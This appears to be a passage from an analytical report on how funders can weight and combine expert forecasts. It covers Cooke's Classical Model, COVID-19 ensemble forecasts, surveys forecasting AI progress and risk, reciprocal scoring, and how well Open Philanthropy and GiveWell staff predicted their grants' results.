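Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting the luck hypothesis rejects the claim that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even when ten questions measure it too roughly for the weights to help. The experts also usually answered all their seed questions in one study, so the test shows that some people are consistently better across similar questions, but not that they will still be better in five years or on a different kind of question.

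Another analysis seems to point the other way. Nane and Cooke recorded where each true value in the ice-sheet study fell in each expert's distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The average position ranged from 0.11 to 0.95 across the 16 questions, but only from 0.40 to 0.57 across the 20 experts. Differences between questions explained about 55% of the total variance, and differences between experts explained less than 2%.

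Weights can't correct errors that the whole panel shares. The average quantile at which true values fall in an expert's distributions is a poor measure of overconfidence. An expert whose true values fall at the 0.01 quantile half the time and at the 0.99 quantile the other half averages 0.5, the same as a perfectly calibrated expert.

Cooke separated the two kinds of error in the 40 panels mentioned earlier. Differences between questions explained 40% of the variance in the position of the true value, while differences between experts explained 8%. Experts explained more of the variance than questions did in whether the 90% interval contained the true value. Performance weights can therefore favour people who give wide enough intervals, but they are much less useful for correcting the panel's shared view of where the answer lies. A funder would improve that view more by recruiting people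 with different evidence. The large differences between questions are also a reason to use varied seed questions, since a few unusual ones could determine who gets the weight.

### Single best guesses

Some funders ask each expert for only one number, and the usual way to combine these numbers is to average them. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging gives poor results even when the funder needs only a single estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. The median of the equal-weight linear pool was close to 200, because a few very high answers can raise an average without changing the median of a pooled distribution much.

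Across 570 forecasts, averaging the medians typically gave an error 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool's median and 1.65 times that of the median from a performance-weighted pool using item weights. The equal-weight pool's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's (1.65/1.46). Most of the improvement came from asking for distributions and pooling them, which requires no seed questions. The comparison also appears biased towards performance weighting, because the weights came from the same questions. The test by Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this problem, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, although these reused the same seeds many times.

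Averaging the other quantiles as well leads to the overconfidence described earlier. The resulting statistical accuracy was below 0.05 in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, attributes the weakness of averaged guesses to fat tails, where enormous errors are common enough to dominate any average. When errors are thin-tailed, as in measurements of people's heights, the average stabilizes as cases are added. When the tails are very fat, new extreme errors keep shifting the average, so adding experts to a panel makes the averaged guess worse, whatever the weights. But when experts give distributions instead of single guesses, larger and more varied panels have better statistical accuracy.

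A few extreme cases can badly distort an average. In Cooke's earlier figures for the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave an average error of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of the equal-weight pool and 2.2 times for the median of the performance-weighted pool. The typical ratio of 1.46 is a better guide to what a funder would gain on an ordinary question.

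Other researchers find a milder problem. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examines more than 169,000 estimates in 73 data sets and also finds fat tails, but most of the fitted curves lie between a normal distribution and one with moderately heavier tails. Averages still converge with errors of that kind, and the paper recommends using the midpoint between the mean and the median of the estimates. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that adding economists to a group stopped helping much after five to ten people, but did not make the forecast worse. Part of the disagreement may come from Cooke's measure, which divides each error by the true value and so becomes huge when that value is near zero. But errors kept growing even when he left out true values below 0.1. His panels also covered less familiar quantities than growth and inflation, and in that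 respect they are closer to a panel on AI safety research.

### Critics and outside tests

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because nobody has a reliable and valid way to measure substantive expertise. An expert might be good at giving intervals for past results and still know little about the funder's question. Cooke (2015), in a reply also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that they had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, answered that only experimental evidence can show whether unequal weights are useful.

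Cooke's data rebut part of the criticism. Performance on some seeds predicts performance on others well enough to improve the Classical Model's score, so the weights contain some real information about experts' performance. But both sets of questions are seeds, which organisers choose partly because their answers are easy to obtain. The tests can't show that the same experts will do better on target questions of a different kind, and the difference between seed and target questions is especially large for forecasts of AI risk.

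The tests also mostly measure performance weighting by the product it is designed to maximise. Nane and Cooke partly checked this by weighting experts with a unit-free version of the CRPS. These combinations were competitive with the Classical Model on statistical accuracy and percentage error, so a funder who prefers to weight experts by a different score may not lose much accuracy.

COVID-19 forecasting provided a more independent test, with a proper score and far more data than any expert panel. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compared equal weights with weights based on each team's weighted interval score over the previous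 12 weeks. The ensembles combined quantiles rather than probabilities, often by taking the median of the teams' answers at each quantile level to limit the effect of any one extreme forecast.

While Ray and colleagues were developing their methods, weighting by past performance improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. They stopped changing the methods in May 2021 and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. In that test, weighting still improved forecasts of deaths but made forecasts of cases worse.

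The difference came from how stable the teams' skill was. Deaths follow reported cases by a few weeks, which gave good models a reliable signal, and a few teams were consistently among the best. Cases had no such signal. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it got by far the best score. The weighting method gave it more influence just before the wave slowed. The model kept predicting growth, and within a few weeks it had the worst score of all. Much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave the following January.

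Ray and colleagues recommend the equally weighted median when relative skill is unstable, and past-performance weights when some forecasters have a stable record of doing well. Their weighting formula differs from Cooke's, and their forecasters were mostly statistical models, so the result isn't a direct test of the Classical Model. But it shows that weights can beat the alternatives on past data and then fail on new forecasts, even when they are based on months of scored forecasts. Relative skill may also be unstable in AI research, as it was for forecasts of cases more than deaths. An expert who foresaw the success of one training method could get the most weight on a panel just as that method stops improving.

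Research on other forecasts is also mixed. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tested five ways of weighting forecasting methods, two of which beat the simple average. Graefe re-examined a sophisticated weighting method for US presidential elections and found that its error was 31% higher than the simple average's. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends starting with equal weights and changing them only with good knowledge of the subject or good evidence about which forecasts are more accurate.

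A funder with seed questions can test performance weighting on its own panel. Colson and Cooke suggest doing this in each new study by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. They suggest considering equal weights if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights. With ten seed questions, eight of them used to set the weights, the result is an average of 45 overlapping tests of two questions each, so the funder should require a clear advantage before giving up equal weights.

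## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress and risk been?

Experts and skilled forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Their past forecasts are imperfect seed questions. The results show who was least wrong, but many of the errors had the same cause, and so far a good short-run record has been little help in deciding whose view of long-run risk to trust.

### How organisers question AI experts now

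Since June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people about AI roughly once a month. The panel includes 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters (selected for outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Panellists see detailed resolution criteria before they answer and can win prizes for accurate forecasts, which are judged by proper scoring rules.

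For most quantities, LEAP asks experts for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Their median answers for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. These quantiles describe only the middle half of a distribution, and the analyst has to assume the shape of the tails, so a funder can't tell whether the experts consider a share of 60% unlikely or almost impossible. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers and combine the curves in a linear pool. The middle half of the pool for work hours runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. Across all such questions, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation, and each expert's uncertainty accounts for the other 49%.

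LEAP weights its experts' answers only to make the respondents resemble the people it invited, so the weights don't account for accuracy. For example, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited, so LEAP gives the answers of respondents with those ties less weight.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of harm instead of progress. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts divided probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave catastrophic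 harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a loss of $100 billion is much less extreme than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind and that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%. They describe the averages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

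In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) broke the risk from each of nine kinds of cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. For one of the nine, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how these factors would change if AI could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave best guesses and confidence intervals using the IDEA procedure. The researchers then drew random values from each expert's distributions many times, multiplied them together in the model and pooled the results. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack.

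The experts varied greatly in how confident they were about assessing their own uncertainty. Seed questions could have shown which of them were right to be confident, but none of the three projects reports using them to weight its experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that such models are difficult to check because there is very little data on harm attributable to AI.

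### Progress came sooner than most people expected

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a longer record. Between June and October of that year, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table, drawn from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities participants gave to four AI outcomes that occurred.

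| Outcome that occurred | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

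The experts did better on all four, but across the 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be partly because subject experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where progress was slow. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. An expert who did well on the AI questions may therefore have understood AI better, or may just have been optimistic about technology in general.

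Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts, which was much more than choosing between the groups did. Even so, the medians did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did not even beat one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

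Forecasters had made similar errors before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Actual scores on tests such as MATH fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

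LEAP's panellists also expected too little progress. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In mid-2025, the median expert expected the best AI score to reach 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most.

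The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, were out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, from a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solutions and a little luck could have changed the score a lot. But Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

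The largest surprise concerned the hardest problems in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median of 277 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter put the chance below 30% and another quarter above 81%. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved at the time of the survey. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

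AI reached this milestone much sooner. Todd reports that OpenAI had an apparent solution to one of the seven problems in September 2026, and that hundreds of other open problems had been solved by October. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

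A 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 when the event happens, but that score doesn't reflect how early the proof came. An expert who spread the 60% evenly from the survey to the end of 2040 would have given a solution by November 2026 less than a 5% chance. An expert who expected AI to keep improving would have put even less of the 60% that early. LEAP also includes questions about earlier dates, and the answers to those will distinguish better between experts.

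### Forecasts that were too high or about right

Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better over a single year. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task, at lower cost, by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
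|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

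The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven percentage points too high. Some respondents had reasoned that AI companies were working especially hard on that test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI sees little reason for the error to change forecasters' views. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

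The survey also included a few questions about risk. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training in biology. Because OpenAI rates its own models, these questions tested how well respondents could predict the company's ratings, not actual harm.

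Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. According to Todd, most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, and none had appeared. Leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much, and events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress to superhuman AI. A funder therefore shouldn't raise every AI forecast. Someone who consistently underestimates benchmark scores may still be right about how slowly gains in those scores lead to economic change, or how often they lead to harm.

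### Ten seed questions, one surprise

Benchmark results are convenient seed questions because they have clear answers and arrive quickly. But the formula for statistical accuracy assumes independent outcomes, and AI benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the survey are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying level of ability. If a new training method raises that level, an expert who did not foresee it will underestimate scores in coding, mathematics and hacking all at once.

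The tournament shows how much this matters. If its four AI outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply that the chance of all four was

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.002,

or one in 500. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply one in 32,000, so the results would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But if a single surprise caused all four, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely one. This was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, so the results would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

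Dependence can also make a calibrated expert fail the Classical Model's test. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions about AI in the same year. One year in ten brings a breakthrough, and each result then has a 50% chance of exceeding the expert's 95% quantile. In the other nine years, no result exceeds it. Over the long run, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of results exceed the 95% quantile, as calibration requires.

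| Results above the 95% quantile, out of ten | Chance if the results are independent | Chance with a shared breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| Four or more | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

With four results above the 95% quantile, the best possible counts in the four ranges are 0, 3, 3 and 4, which give a statistical accuracy of 0.008. According to the formula, a calibrated expert should do this badly less than 1% of the time, but here it happens more than 8% of the time. When it does, the model would give the calibrated expert almost no weight.

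A standard formula shows how many independent questions would provide as much information about how often results exceed the quantile:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between any two questions. In this example, two results both exceed the quantile 2.5% of the time, which makes r about 0.47. The ten questions are therefore worth about two independent ones. If the analyst used n = 2 instead of n = 10 in the statistical accuracy formula, the score for the same shares would rise from 0.008 to 0.50. Asking more questions of the same kind would hardly help, because even a hundred would be worth only 2.1.

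Shared surprises can hide overconfidence as well. A second expert might set lower 95% quantiles, so that every result exceeds them in a breakthrough year and none does in other years. Results would exceed this expert's quantiles twice as often as they should, but in the nine years out of ten without a breakthrough, the expert would look just as good as the calibrated one.

Nobody has established the value of r for AI forecasts. The mixed errors in the 2025 survey suggest that it is well below 1, at least for forecasts one year ahead. An organiser can reduce the problem by choosing seed questions from different years and with different causes of success or failure. If ten finished projects all used the same training method, one surprise could affect them all, just as it can with ten benchmarks. But a question about hydrogen prices, though almost independent of AI progress, shows little about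 whether someone can judge an AI safety proposal.

Forecasts of harm face the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at avoiding detection. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, and experts think AI is equally likely to give each step a 10% or a 90% chance of success. The attack has a 3% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but a 30% chance if AI will be either good at all five or bad at all five.

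The Delphi panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, which leaves the overall chance similarly ambiguous. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all depended on the same event, it could be no higher than the largest of the separate probabilities. A funder who needs the overall chance has to ask forecasters for it directly.

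### Short-run records and long-run risk

Even a large set of independent seed questions might not help with forecasts of catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking how well different kinds of forecaster do on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, and using the results to weight their longer-range forecasts. Murphy and colleagues also plan to compare LEAP panellists' short-run accuracy with their long-run views. However, in the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

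Weighting participants by their short-run records would therefore not have predictably raised or lowered the tournament's risk estimates, but it would have made them less stable, because they would have depended on fewer people. The records do not show that either the worried or the unworried participants were better forecasters.

A weak relationship could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If luck accounted for half of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. Any effect of skill is also harder to detect because the participants were all fairly skilled. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

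A larger obstacle is that people who disagreed strongly about existential risk often gave similar answers to the short-run questions. When both sides expect the same result, that result can't show which side is right about 2100. A more useful question, which will resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, while experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1. A no would be weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1.

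For now, a funder has some reason to weight forecasts of next year's project results by track record, but much less reason to do so for the probability of a catastrophe decades away. For long-run questions, it is better to weight experts equally and show the range of their answers, because readers would take a single weighted number as a sign that track records had settled the disagreement.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

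An organiser can't pay forecasters for accuracy when there is no outcome to score them against. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying them for predicting each other's forecasts instead. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and rewards each person for being close to the other team's median. If the members of one team expect the other to research the question carefully and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

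This reasoning depends on what the forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if they all agree. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, none of them can gain by changing theirs. But if everyone knows that one of them will always do the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, 500 million is the only stable choice.

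To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. Median accuracy was almost the same in the first two groups (0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the lottery group's average) and lower in the lottery group (0.34).

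The group that predicted the panel did slightly worse when the researchers scored all five quantiles, from 5% to 95%. But we can learn little from this comparison about the quality of the distributions, because the researchers added up the squared distances between each quantile and the outcome, which is not a proper score for quantiles. In their example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as the five quantiles for a temperature, and the outcome is 75, for a total of 1,125. A forecaster who answered 80 five times would be claiming no uncertainty, yet would get a much better (lower) score of 125. The experiment supports using reciprocal scoring for best guesses, but a funder who wants calibrated tails would need a different test.

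In a second test, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

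The teams' forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000, close to their 75th percentile. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Teams that read the same models and news can agree closely and still make the same mistake.

Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to hide unusual opinions. Suppose someone cares about being right with strength α and about winning the prize with strength π, and loses out in proportion to the squared error on each. The best report is then

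(α × own belief + π × expected median of the other team) / (α + π).

In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster's own belief is the same as the forecast they expect from others, because all forecasters receive equally good evidence and treat their own estimate as the best guess of what others will say. This assumption doesn't fit AI risk, where people know that they disagree. A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, and expects the other team's median to be 2%, should report 11% if stating their true belief and winning the prize matter equally to them, or 3.8% if the prize matters nine times as much. After the COVID-19 test, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

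Nearly a quarter of LEAP's experts expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the panel's median was 75%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for moving towards 75%, whereas LEAP's ordinary scoring rewards them for being closer to the truth.

Large teams reduce one version of this problem, in which a forecaster ignores useful evidence because the other team may not have it. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. For a team of 12, the chance is 28%. Even when someone finds it, the team's median will not move unless that person convinces the others.

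Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring for topics such as long-range scenarios and the effects of measures to reduce risk. Organisers who use it should include some questions that will resolve soon. In the COVID-19 test, the forecasts of total deaths could soon be checked, which revealed an error that the teams' close agreement had hidden.

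## What do funders' own forecasts of their grants show?

A funder can check its forecasts of ordinary grants much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, and GiveWell, which directs donations to global health programmes, have both published how their staff's predictions turned out. Both found their staff fairly well calibrated, but the predictions were mostly about yes-or-no milestones, and Open Philanthropy's staff were not very good at telling successes from failures. GiveWell found much larger errors when it later estimated how much good some of its grants had done.

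### Open Philanthropy's predictions

Open Philanthropy staff who recommend a grant write up the case for it and can add predictions, each with a probability and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives examples such as a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Other predictions concern hiring, whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant, or whether a trusted expert will think the work is "very good". The person who made the prediction usually marks it true or false when the grant comes up for renewal or after the date has passed. According to Coefficient Giving, its grantmakers still often make such predictions, although it closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026.

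By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false.

| Stated probability | Number of predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

Most rows are close to what a calibrated forecaster would get. The clear exception is the last row, where only five of eight events happened. Eight predictions are very few, but if each event had a 95% chance, three or more would fail to happen less than 1% of the time. The first row also suggests overconfidence. Staff gave those 44 events an average chance of 6%, so two or three should have happened, but five did. Across both rows, staff were almost sure of 52 predictions and got eight wrong, when a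 calibrated forecaster would have got about three wrong. Prieto advises the typical forecaster at Open Philanthropy to be less bold when something feels almost certain.

The average Brier score was 0.217. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, whatever happened. The Brier score splits into three parts in the same way as the interval score:

0.250 (uncertainty) − 0.037 (discrimination) + 0.004 (miscalibration) = 0.217.

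Correcting every calibration error would therefore have improved the score to only 0.213. The larger weakness is discrimination, which Prieto calls resolution and which could have been as high as 0.25. In this respect the staff were closer to the archivist, who gives every project the same forecast, than to someone who knows in advance which projects will succeed. Prieto says the staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspects that people can become calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while discrimination takes research into each question. Prieto is unsure whether that research would be worth the time. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the Metaculus community scored 0.15, but both groups answered different questions from the staff and could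 update their forecasts.

Open Philanthropy's longer-range predictions were about as accurate as its shorter ones, though only 13% of all its predictions were about outcomes four or more years away. Staff chose their own questions and may have avoided long-range ones that seemed too hard to predict. On PredictionBook, a website where users also choose what to predict, long-range forecasts score better than short-range ones. But in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose the questions, accuracy fell as the time to the outcome grew.

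Much AI safety research is meant to pay off later than that, and older forecasts reveal little about how predictable such effects are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to check, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with. For example, one forecaster predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can judge whether this came true without knowing how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

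### Who marked the predictions, and which ones

Prieto warns that people who mark their own predictions may choose easy events or interpret unclear results in their own favour. Evidence from medicine suggests this could matter. *Treatment Success in Cancer* compares 50 trials run by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) with 84 publicly sponsored ones. The results significantly favoured the new treatment in 42% of GSK's trials, but the investigators judged it better in 80%. In the publicly sponsored trials, the figures were 25% and 44%. The investigators may have had good reasons that a single statistical test doesn't capture, but the difference is large enough that a funder should ask someone other than the forecaster to mark the results.

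The marked predictions were also not a random sample. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 45% had no verdict. Staff had not yet marked 487 of these, mainly because they were waiting to see whether the grant would be renewed. They had left another 115 unassessed for reasons such as vague wording, checks that would take too long, or a condition that was never met. Grants that might be renewed have probably gone better than most, so the missing results could include more successes.

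A reader commenting on the figures suggested that staff may inflate their forecasts to get a grant approved, which could explain the overconfidence above 90%. Heavy inflation should also cause overconfidence at slightly lower probabilities. Staff gave 265 events a chance between 60% and 90%, and 70% of them happened. Even if every forecast was at the top of its range in the table, the events happened only seven percentage points less often than predicted. Any inflation was therefore modest, provided staff marked the results fairly.

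### GiveWell's forecasts and reviews

GiveWell publishes forecasts on its grant pages, so outsiders can check them. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 of these forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. The resolved forecasts were slightly too extreme at both ends. For instance, events that staff had given a 10% to 20% chance (17% on average) happened 25% of the time.

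GiveWell also posts some of its questions on Metaculus to get outside views. In 2024, Metaculus and other contributors offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments on the questions, and some commenters provided kinds of information that GiveWell hadn't seen. The prizes rewarded the comments, not the forecasts, so the contest doesn't show whether outsiders predict grant results better than staff do.

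GiveWell learned more from the forecasts it couldn't resolve. In January 2022 it funded a programme that installs chlorine dispensers where villagers collect drinking water. Staff gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, their best estimate would put the programme at "6x to 8x" as cost-effective as giving people cash, or higher. They hadn't updated the estimate by then because they had too little new data. The wording was also ambiguous, since it didn't specify whether an estimate of 7x would be high enough.

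GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that GiveWell had assumed about half of the people in the programme would treat their water with chlorine, but the real share was closer to a sixth. The organisation running the programme had been measuring chlorine use itself. GiveWell thinks the organisation's surveyors departed from the written procedure, probably in choosing households and in reading the chlorine tests. GiveWell found the problem only because it had funded a separate study in some of the same areas. If staff had used the programme's own data to resolve a forecast of chlorine use, they could have marked a false forecast as true. A funder should therefore decide in advance who will measure the outcome, and avoid relying only on the grantee.

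Forecasts of milestones also don't cover how much a grant achieved. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* compares the original estimates for two grants in Nigeria with estimates made a few years later.

| Programme | Deaths averted, original estimate | Deaths averted, later estimate | Later estimate divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | 4,300 | 7,900 | 1.8 |
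| Vitamin A supplements | 2,200 | 450 | 0.2 |

Suppose GiveWell had given an 80% chance that the vaccination grant would avert at least 3,000 deaths. That forecast would have come true, and it would get the same Brier score whether the grant averted 3,100 deaths or 7,900. A 95% quantile would have shown whether staff had allowed for a result almost twice as good as their best guess. Open Philanthropy's form lets staff predict a range, but they record only whether the prediction was true, not how far off it was.

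Best guesses can also make decisions look clearer than they are. Alex Cohen, a programme director at GiveWell, describes the temptation to reject a programme because its estimated cost-effectiveness is 8 and the threshold is 10, despite the "huge error bands" around the 8. The vaccination programme was near the threshold when GiveWell first considered it, and he thinks turning it down would have been a mistake. A distribution would have shown staff that the programme had a good chance of being well above the threshold.

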